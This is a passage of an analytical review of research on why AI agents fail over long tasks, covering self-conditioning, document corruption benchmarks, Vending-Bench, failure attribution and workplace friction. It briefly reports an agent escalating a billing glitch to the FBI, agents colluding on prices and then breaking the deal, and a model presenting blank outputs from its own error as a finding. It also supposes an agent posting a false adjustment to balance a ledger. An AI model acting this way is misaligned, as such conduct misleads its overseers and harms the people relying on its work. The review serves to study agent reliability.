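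One of their tests comes close to isolating the harm done by the earlier conversation. After sending all the pieces, the simulated user repeated the whole list in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 out of 100 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the repetition. It scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The list contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

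The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, even though thinking was found to remove self-conditioning in the task of keeping a total. A model can recompute an old total, whereas in a conversation it can easily mistake the assumptions in an old answer for the user's requirements. Laban and Hayashi found that reasoning models wrote longer replies, and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

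Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than unreliability in the models themselves. This may well explain the first wrong guess, but it doesn't explain why a full restatement fails to undo the damage. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on mathematics problems.

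In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. In a smaller comparison, padding the neutral replies to the length of the ones they replaced made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from having less text.

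The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would probably have changed on any second attempt, so the net gain of 108 successes is a better measure of the edit's effect than the 51% of failures that became successes. Results improved on tasks that required calling the right software functions and got worse on coding tasks, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are worth keeping.

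Other studies find that old text both helps and harms. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, one-sentence summaries of a model's earlier replies often worked as well as the full text. *LUMINA* (2026) found that cutting old history helped Qwen3 and Gemma 3 agents on one simulated task but began to hurt GPT-4o, a much larger model.

### Do errors become more erratic?

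If small random slips accumulate, repeated attempts at a long task should end in different places. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by having models attempt the same questions at least 30 times. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

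An agent that always fails the same software test has an incoherence of 0. For a test it passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p × (1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. Over a set of tests, incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the last attempt failed.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, and in every setting incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning and the number of actions. Questions that take more reasoning are usually harder, so they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were more erratic. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

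*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* replies that the comparison may reflect the questions used. A short, plausible argument might support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more even if length itself had no effect. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence is only a share of error, so an almost perfect model can still have very high incoherence. This is right. By the formula for a single test, an agent that passes 99% of the time has an incoherence of 99%.

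The measure still helps in deciding what to do about failures, because high incoherence on long tasks means that a fresh attempt might avoid many of them. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment. Hägele and colleagues suspect that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. They did not test this, and the variance could also come from one random choice early on that sends runs in very different directions.

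### Which results hold for current models?

The evidence for self-conditioning, as distinct from inherited errors, comes from 2025 models that answered without trained reasoning, so the effect may not apply to current agents that reason before they act. Li and colleagues edited conversations and found that a newer model's own earlier words can still mislead it, but those words included reasonable guesses and useful drafts as well as mistakes.

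Early assumptions remain a problem for newer models. When Laban repeated the conversation tests on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss in accuracy had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

Current models also still get worse as the number of steps grows. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that builds and runs a 3D scene. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages fell to about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and so did Fable 5.1's in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra declined least in another harness, Codex CLI. The test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of difficulty or earlier errors, so it doesn't show why scores fall.

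### How far the human backlog resembles this

Self-conditioning resembles the backlog loop in Rudolph and Repenning's model of human teams because problems lead to more problems in both, but time pressure drives the human loop. A team can clear its backlog during a quiet hour, whereas an agent that pauses for an hour returns to the same text. A moderate backlog also makes a team work faster, but Sinha and colleagues found no level of errors that improved accuracy, which fell steadily as errors increased.

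An inherited error is perhaps more like the backlog, because the harm from either should stop once someone deals with it. Self-conditioning may continue even after the agent has fixed a mistake, because the mistake can stay in the context window. The errors that Sinha and colleagues planted stayed uncorrected, so their experiment can't show whether a visible correction would have cancelled the harm. In the heart operations that Solis-Trapala and colleagues analysed, minor events made a team less able to cope later even when the team had compensated for them.

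## Do long runs fail through many small errors or a few large ones?

The accounts agent could ruin the month-end accounts in three ways. It could get a few pence wrong on hundreds of invoices until the ledger no longer balances. This is slow wear, and correcting any one mistake would not save the run. It could make a single decisive error, such as merging two vendors' records and spoiling a tenth of the ledger in one step. Or it could misread one delivery date, which does no harm until the agent finds no goods in stock, cancels the payment and starts a dispute with the vendor. This small error becomes decisive later because of how the agent reacts.

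None of the petty circumstances Clausewitz describes stops the traveller, so they seem most like slow wear. The growing gap in Penrose Labs' year of accounts could have come from any of the three.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated edits by a model. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and sheet music, with about six real examples of each.

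Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back together in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers can score the result without writing a correct answer for every edit. For each kind of document, a program extracts the content and compares it with the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

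A run has ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The model makes each edit in a fresh session, where it sees the current files, the new instruction and some irrelevant documents, but none of its earlier replies. Errors can therefore pass from one edit to the next only through those files.

The 19 models lost half of the content on average. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about a quarter. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and progress on the benchmark was fast. GPT 4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. The weakest models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but introduced errors, which are harder for a user to notice.

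Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a type of document if it preserves at least 98% of the document after 20 edits. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 types. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on prose, and better on local changes than on edits that reorganise the whole document, such as splitting and merging.

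Further tests varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT 5.4:

| Condition | Kept after 2 edits | Kept after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Without irrelevant documents | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

(The last two rows come from a smaller test on five types of document, without irrelevant files, so they are comparable with each other but not with the rest.)

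Removing the irrelevant documents made almost no difference after two edits but improved results by six percentage points after 20. Short tests can also miss differences between models. GPT 5 fell from 91.5% after two edits to 48.3% at the end, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1% to 64.1%.

All four models tested did worse, by an average of about six points, when they had tools for reading and writing files and running code. A program can move a thousand ledger entries without mistyping any of them, but few of the edits could be done by a short program alone, and using the tools gave the models more text to read. GPT 4.1, which ran code for only 10% of its edits, lost nine points, while GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% and lost three. The harness was basic, so this is weak evidence about well-designed agents.

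In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* warned against reading too much into the study. The benchmark is a stress test with little human checking between steps, and it measures whether content survives, not whether the edits achieved what the user wanted. The note adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the note gives no figures for how much these measures help.

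### Less damage than compounding predicts

If a model kept the same share of the remaining content on every round trip, its score after ten round trips would be its first score to the power of ten. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.968¹⁰ is about 72%, but it actually kept 80.9%. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Kept after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Kept after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
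| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 0.04% | 14.7% |

All 19 models kept more content than they would have if losses had compounded at a constant rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 2.8% of the remaining content per round trip in the first half of a run and 1.4% in the second half. For Claude Opus 4.6, the loss fell from 4.5% to 1.7%.

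One likely reason is that the edits repeat. Most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its reversal ten times, it kept 94.0% after the first round trip and 87.1% after the tenth. With varied edits on the same set of documents, it ended at 66.9%. The first use of an edit seems to do nearly as much damage as the next nine combined. An agent that met a new kind of job at every step might therefore decay faster than the published curves suggest.

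Differences between documents would also slow the average decay, as the mixture of safe and risky runs did. Suppose a quarter of the documents lost 12.8% of their remaining content on every round trip and the others lost nothing. The average content remaining would be 96.8% after one round trip and 81% after ten, almost exactly Gemini's result, even though each document's rate of loss stayed constant. The contrast between Python and most other types shows that documents differ a great deal.

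Some lost content also comes back. The separate drops in Gemini's score add up to 22.2 points per run, but its final loss was 19.1, so it must have regained about three points in other round trips. The published averages don't show how much each of these causes contributes. The decay slows but doesn't stop. In a longer test, GPT 5.4 fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, even though it was mostly repeating edits by then.

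### A few bad edits do most of the damage

Very different runs could produce these smooth averages. One model might lose 3% of the remaining content on every round trip, while another has a 10% chance of losing 30% on each round trip and otherwise loses nothing. Both keep 74% on average after ten round trips, but the first model damages every document and the second leaves 35% of them undamaged.

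Real runs seem to fail more through a few large errors than through many small ones. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. Critical failures accounted for between 81% and 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in 62% of its runs. They conclude that models do not fail through "death by a thousand cuts", and that stronger models do better mainly because they have fewer critical failures and have them later.

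The remaining gradual decline is small. Over the ten round trips, drops of less than ten points lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by a total of 3.0 points, Claude Opus 4.6's by 4.3 points and GPT 5.4's by 6.3 points.

However, a large drop need not come from one large mistake. A model that rewrites a ledger of 400 entries might apply one wrong rule to all of them or make 40 unrelated slips. Either could lower the score by ten points in a single round trip, and the program scores the document only after both edits are finished. The experiment shows that the damage is concentrated in a few edits, but it doesn't show whether those edits contain few errors or many. The result also depends on the choice of a ten-point threshold, since a run that lost nine points on each of several round trips would have no critical failures.

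The averages show no sign that earlier damage makes a critical failure more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. If that hazard rate had stayed constant, 49% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 38% did. This isn't conclusive, because a mixture of fragile and sturdy documents would also produce a falling hazard rate. In de Leval's heart operations, minor events seemed to leave teams less able to handle a major one. Testing for the same effect here would require checking whether small losses tend to come before large ones in the same run.

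### The vending business that closed itself

An agent in DELEGATE-52 starts afresh with every edit, so it can't react to its earlier mistakes. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) studied agents that could. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business, emailing suppliers, setting prices and sending a helper agent to stock the machine. It started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and could continue for up to 2,000 messages.

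The work is not difficult, and some runs went very well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business ended its five runs worth an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Many of the failures began with the same misreading. A supplier's email would give an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent would assume the goods had arrived and tell the helper to stock the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the helper would report an error. A person would probably have checked again that evening.

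In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent concluded that the system had failed and announced that the business was closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made the same mistake about a delivery, looked for someone to resolve it, and later began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. (The meltdown detector of Khanal and colleagues would have had no tool calls to measure.)

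These runs are the clearest examples of a small error that later becomes decisive. The misreading was recoverable, but the agent's reaction to it ended the run. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did recover after giving up on the business. Hundreds of messages later, it reread an old email, realised that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and started selling again.

This explanation comes from reading the logs. Backlund and Petersson did not restart a failed run from the morning of the delivery with the date read correctly, so the same agents might still have gone wrong over something else.

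The paper examined whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after reaching that limit, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a full memory was clearly not necessary for a collapse.

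Later versions are harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a year-long simulation with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version where agents compete on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

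Competition lowers everyone's income, so the $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 or with the 2025 results. An average balance also doesn't show whether any individual run collapsed. The newer results therefore show that some agents can keep a business going for a year, but not whether misreading a delivery can still ruin the business.

### Finding the decisive step

Other researchers start with failed runs and look for the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures by teams of AI agents. They call an error in a failed run decisive if the run would succeed once the mistaken action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to be correct too. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as the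 decisive one.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it always makes the earliest mistake in a run decisive, even if that mistake was harmless. All the steps before it are correct, and the definition makes all the later ones correct too, so the changed run would succeed. In practice, the annotators used their judgment to look for the most serious mistakes, without rerunning anything.

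Three experts spent 84 hours looking for the step that caused each of the 184 failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before they discussed them. AI models did much worse. The best automatic method found the exact step in 14.2% of cases, and accuracy was close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In each run, they looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. Half of these errors came at least 48 steps before the run ended. In one example, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of accommodation for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different budget mistake but left the accommodation total unchanged, so the finished plan was wrong.

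The trip is another case of a small error that persists until it ruins the result. The planning agent built the rest of the plan on a wrong figure but, unlike the agent in the vending business, didn't overreact to anything. The gap of 48 steps shows only that agents carried on for a long time after the error, not how long the error stayed harmless or when it became too late to repair.

These steps may also be hard to identify reliably. Two *LongRCA Bench* annotators reading the same run chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements and dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed, some because the cause remained ambiguous. The best automatic method matched the final labels 24.1% of the time. The difficulty of reading long logs may explain much of the disagreement between annotators, but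 they would also disagree if several errors had contributed to a failure and there was no single cause.

The timing of decisive errors varies between datasets. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that they tend to come early in Who&When. In the 486 failed runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examines, they often came in the middle or later, and most arose when the agent was reasoning about what it had already seen. At least two of three annotators agreed on a label for more than 90% of those runs, a much higher rate than in *LongRCA Bench*. The datasets use different tasks and definitions, so neither pattern can be assumed to hold generally.

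Annotators in all of these studies pick one decisive step per run. Even when a run failed through many small errors, they have to choose one step, unless the researchers discard the run. The labels therefore can't show how often runs fail this way.

### Changing one action and running it again

Changing a step and seeing what happens is more convincing. Who&When Pro, a larger dataset that *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failures made by fault injection. Its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This proves that one error can be enough, but not how often it is, because they discarded every run that succeeded despite the error. The runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps, and inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that can help a model guess the answer.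 It also found that in another dataset, which has both inserted and natural errors, a simple program that reads one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but lost to it on natural ones.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, started from natural failures. Small models worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, paying refunds, recalling products and correcting stock records. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and gave each one to 13 stronger models. Each stronger model could replace the action at one step of its choice. The software then restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, then did the same with the agent's original action for comparison, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help.

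The agent succeeded 51.3 percentage points more often with corrections from Grok 4.7, the best model, than with its original actions. Using the most successful of the 13 corrections for each run would raise the success rate to 72.3%, and only five of the 62 runs never succeeded with any correction. Changing a single action could therefore turn failure into success in most of these runs.

The tasks favour this result, because Canale and Soulis designed them so that one overlooked fact would change the right action. They also kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again, which leaves out runs that failed through bad luck. They excluded runs that reached the step limit, where accumulated small delays would show up, but this hardly matters because only five of those runs had left the task unfinished, compared with 124 ordinary failures.

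A repair can succeed at a step other than the one where things first went wrong. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email him, but the email was missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three out of five. Across all the runs, any two models chose the same step 62% of the time. Much of the disagreement among human annotators may also come from readers choosing different points at which the same run could have been saved.

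Replaying a run from many different steps could help distinguish the three patterns. If small errors slowly wore the run down, no single correction should rescue it. If one large error did the damage, correcting that step should work, and later corrections should work only if the damage can be undone. If the agent misread a delivery date, a repair should stay possible for a long time, until the agent does something it can't undo. In one test of this kind, Canale and Soulis had GPT-6.1 Sol correct the final step of every run. This raised the success rate by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when the model could choose the step, so some runs could still be saved at the very end. But Canale and Soulis didn't test each run step by step, so their results don't show how long a repair usually stays possible.

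## How much of the friction comes from the task's surroundings?

Clausewitz's traveller is delayed because the station has no horses and the road is bad, not because he makes a mistake. An accounts agent can run into similar trouble when a purchase order is missing, the vendor database is down, or a colleague changes a file halfway through the run.

Watts's eight sources of friction offer a way to sort these difficulties. He was writing about armies, so the counterparts below are an analogy:

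| Source of friction in war | Counterpart for an accounts agent | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | None | – |
| Physical exertion | A context window that fills up | Loose |
| Imperfect information | Unclear instructions, missing or outdated records | Close |
| Internal friction | Two systems that list the same vendor under different names, or two agents editing one ledger | Close |
| Chance | An outage, or a file that someone changes during the run | Close |
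| Limits on the use of force | Permissions, spending limits, a cap on steps | Fairly close |
| An enemy with a will of his own | A fraudster who sends false invoices | Only if someone works against the agent |
| Mismatch of ends and means | An instruction to make the ledger balance, when the company wants it to be right | Close |

An agent doing a month-end reconciliation faces nothing like the danger Clausewitz describes, and only a loose equivalent of exertion. Long runs can make an agent less accurate, as long marches do a soldier, but a fresh session clears the context window at once, whereas a soldier has to sleep. Most office work also has no enemy, who is always present in Clausewitz's book.

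The last row is the easiest to overlook. An agent that can't find the source of a £300 discrepancy could post a false adjustment of £300, and the ledger would balance. Nothing in the surroundings has broken down. The person who set the task chose a target that is easy to check but can be met without achieving the real aim.

Difficult surroundings can also make a task longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, and notes that repeated failures can turn 20 operations into 80. If each operation had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of success would fall from 82% to 45%. But the agent's own mistakes also cause repeats, so a long run doesn't prove that the surroundings were difficult. Step counts can also mislead because few of the steps may matter. In the paper's main example,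 an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but the only parts that mattered were two changes to the outside world: a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person.

### METR's messiness scores

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, was an early attempt to measure how much untidy conditions matter. It lists 16 features that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, and each task's messiness score was the number of features it had.

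Messy tasks also tended to be long, so METR compared agents' success rates with the rates predicted from task length. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, relative to that prediction. METR's tasks were fairly tidy, with an average score of about 3 and none above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. However, agents were improving about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, so messiness did not seem to be a separate barrier to progress.

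METR chose the features partly because it expected the models of the time to struggle with them. It warns that this probably exaggerates the link between the features and failure and makes the scores less useful for later models.

The score also mixes friction with other things. A task gets a point if its environment changes while the agent works, if mistakes are irreversible, if it needs real-time coordination, or if an opponent can exploit weak play. All of these would fit in Watts's list. But a task also gets a point if the situation is novel or if the instructions don't explain how the result will be scored, and in those cases the agent may mainly need judgement. We can't tell from the total alone which kind of feature hurt the agent's performance.

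METR says its current horizons use the original method with a larger set of tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A clearer brief might have prevented the misread instructions. It's less obvious what change to the surroundings would have prevented the poor choices.

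### Freelance projects with tidy surroundings

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on long, varied work but leaves out most of the task's surroundings. It draws on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural designs, animations, product designs and data analyses. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours.

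The agent receives a written brief and the input files, and must deliver finished work. Trained evaluators then compare that work with the professional's version. A project counts as a success only if the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. This score, called the automation rate, gives no partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

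The benchmark excludes projects that required interaction with other people, and each brief and its files were checked to make sure they contained enough information to do the job. No client changes the requirements halfway through, and no colleague edits the files. Brand and Burnham (2026) review this and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

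Even so, the best agent in October 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Missing colleagues and changing requirements can't have caused those failures, though awkward software and ambiguous wording may have contributed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents submitted corrupt or empty files, skipped parts of the instructions, or delivered poor, inconsistent work. A reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) quoted figures in which 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

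Work that falls below a professional standard suggests a lack of skill. An empty file is more like friction, because a small fault can waste hours of usable work. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index, gave an example that could be either. An agent may design a beautiful window, but no client will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong. The agent may have miscopied a number, or it may not understand how to turn a drawing into something a builder can use.

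Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The projects had been self-contained from the start, so the agents must have become better at the work itself, including its small technical difficulties.

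GPT-6 Astra fails about four in five freelance projects, most of which took a professional less than two days, even though it can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. Possible reasons are that the projects involve more drawing, modelling and video than METR's tasks, and that people rather than a program judge the results. But changing surroundings can't explain the gap, since the surroundings hardly change during the freelance projects.

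### Scattered files and changing duties

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reintroduces one source of friction by scattering the facts an agent needs across thousands of files, including Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Its projects represent several weeks of office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

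The same model scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, but this doesn't show that scattered information caused the difference. The benchmarks contain different work, and missing one detail is enough to fail an AA-Briefcase task, whereas a client might not notice or care. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same project twice, once with all the files and once with only the relevant ones.

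Another benchmark, ORGWorld, changes an agent's responsibilities during a simulated nine-hour workday. The agent has to keep up with its duties and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20% of their workdays. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 69.6%.

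Most models still fail when their duties change, but the best one keeps up on most days. Claude Fable 5.2 did better at this than on the self-contained freelance projects. This suggests that unstable surroundings are not the main obstacle for an agent of this kind, although keeping up with office duties may just be easier than designing a building.

### Doing the work of a research institute

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tests agents on its own staff's work. These tests keep more of a task's surroundings than benchmarks usually do, and the people judging the results know exactly what they want.

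Epoch AI describes an early trial in which its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, moved part of an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article that looked acceptable but had so many problems with style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again.

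The footnote problem is almost entirely friction. Copying an article is simple, but Google Docs and Substack handle footnotes differently, so the footnotes need extra work. The bad article had more to do with skill and judgement. Even so, Ho expected AI to manage the simpler job only a little sooner. He gave it a 50% chance of moving a whole article by mid-2028, and the same chance of writing a publishable one by late 2028 or early 2029.

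Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger trial that Epoch ran in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

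The staff graded the results against a list of things they would expect from a colleague, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that the items the models met may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

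Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a November trial met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which fell short even though they lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. In another failure, Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read. Fable and the other leading models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

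Epoch's choice of tasks makes judgement look somewhat more important than it is in the whole job. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each simple task once a model can do it, the remaining failures will mostly be on tasks that call for judgement.

### Friction between agents

Internal friction is easiest to see when several agents share a job. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the records of agent teams that had worked on programming, mathematics and other tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: problems with how people had designed the team or specified its task, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Agents working at cross purposes accounted for roughly a third of the failures.

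In one example, a supervising agent wanted another agent to log in to an account. The second agent could see from the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't pass this on, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gave up. The team had all the information it needed to log in, but the username requirement never reached the agent making the decisions.

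The study shows how teams fail, but it doesn't measure how much teamwork itself hurts performance, since an agent working alone might have failed the same tasks for other reasons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same overall computing budget, across 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

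Because the budget was held equal, much of that loss must come from dividing and coordinating the work. This is as close as anyone has come to measuring internal friction among agents. The result applies to models from 2025, and current ones may coordinate better. It also depends heavily on the task. In a month-end reconciliation, separate agents could check separate invoices, but a team would have more trouble tracing a single discrepancy through a chain of related entries.

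### Friction or judgement?

Real work may be harder than benchmark work because it often calls for judgement, such as deciding what matters or when a result is good enough, and for knowledge that nobody has written down. This difficulty has little to do with friction, since an agent without that judgement and knowledge would fail even if every file were in place and every tool worked.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether better surroundings would have prevented the failure. If a colleague could have supplied the missing fact in a sentence, the problem was imperfect information, which is on Watts's list. Suppose a company always pays one vendor late because of an old dispute, and nobody tells the accounts agent. The agent mistakenly pays on time, but one line in its instructions would have prevented this.

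Epoch's crowded chart fails this test. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style, so a lack of information can't be the main explanation. A designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. Knowing how much to leave out is a skill that the designer might struggle to put into words.

In the failed pilot experiment, friction caused the error and poor judgement let it ruin the result. Setting a limit too low is a small technical slip that people often make. A careful researcher would see that a fifth of the runs had come back blank, suspect the set-up, raise the limit and run the experiment again, which would take about an hour. GPT-6 Astra had the same evidence and took it for a discovery. This would not have surprised Clausewitz, who thought that a good general needs experience of friction to overcome it where he can. Cases like this mean that nobody can divide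 failures neatly between friction and judgement.

There are signs that judgement accounts for more of the friction as models improve. The Decoder reports that weaker models stumble over basic execution on AA-Briefcase, while better models make different kinds of error. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that AI still falls well behind people in important areas, but that this unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, had early access to the model and was describing his own impressions. Most of his examples are single pieces of work in which little outside the task could interfere, so they provide little evidence about outages or colleagues who change the files.

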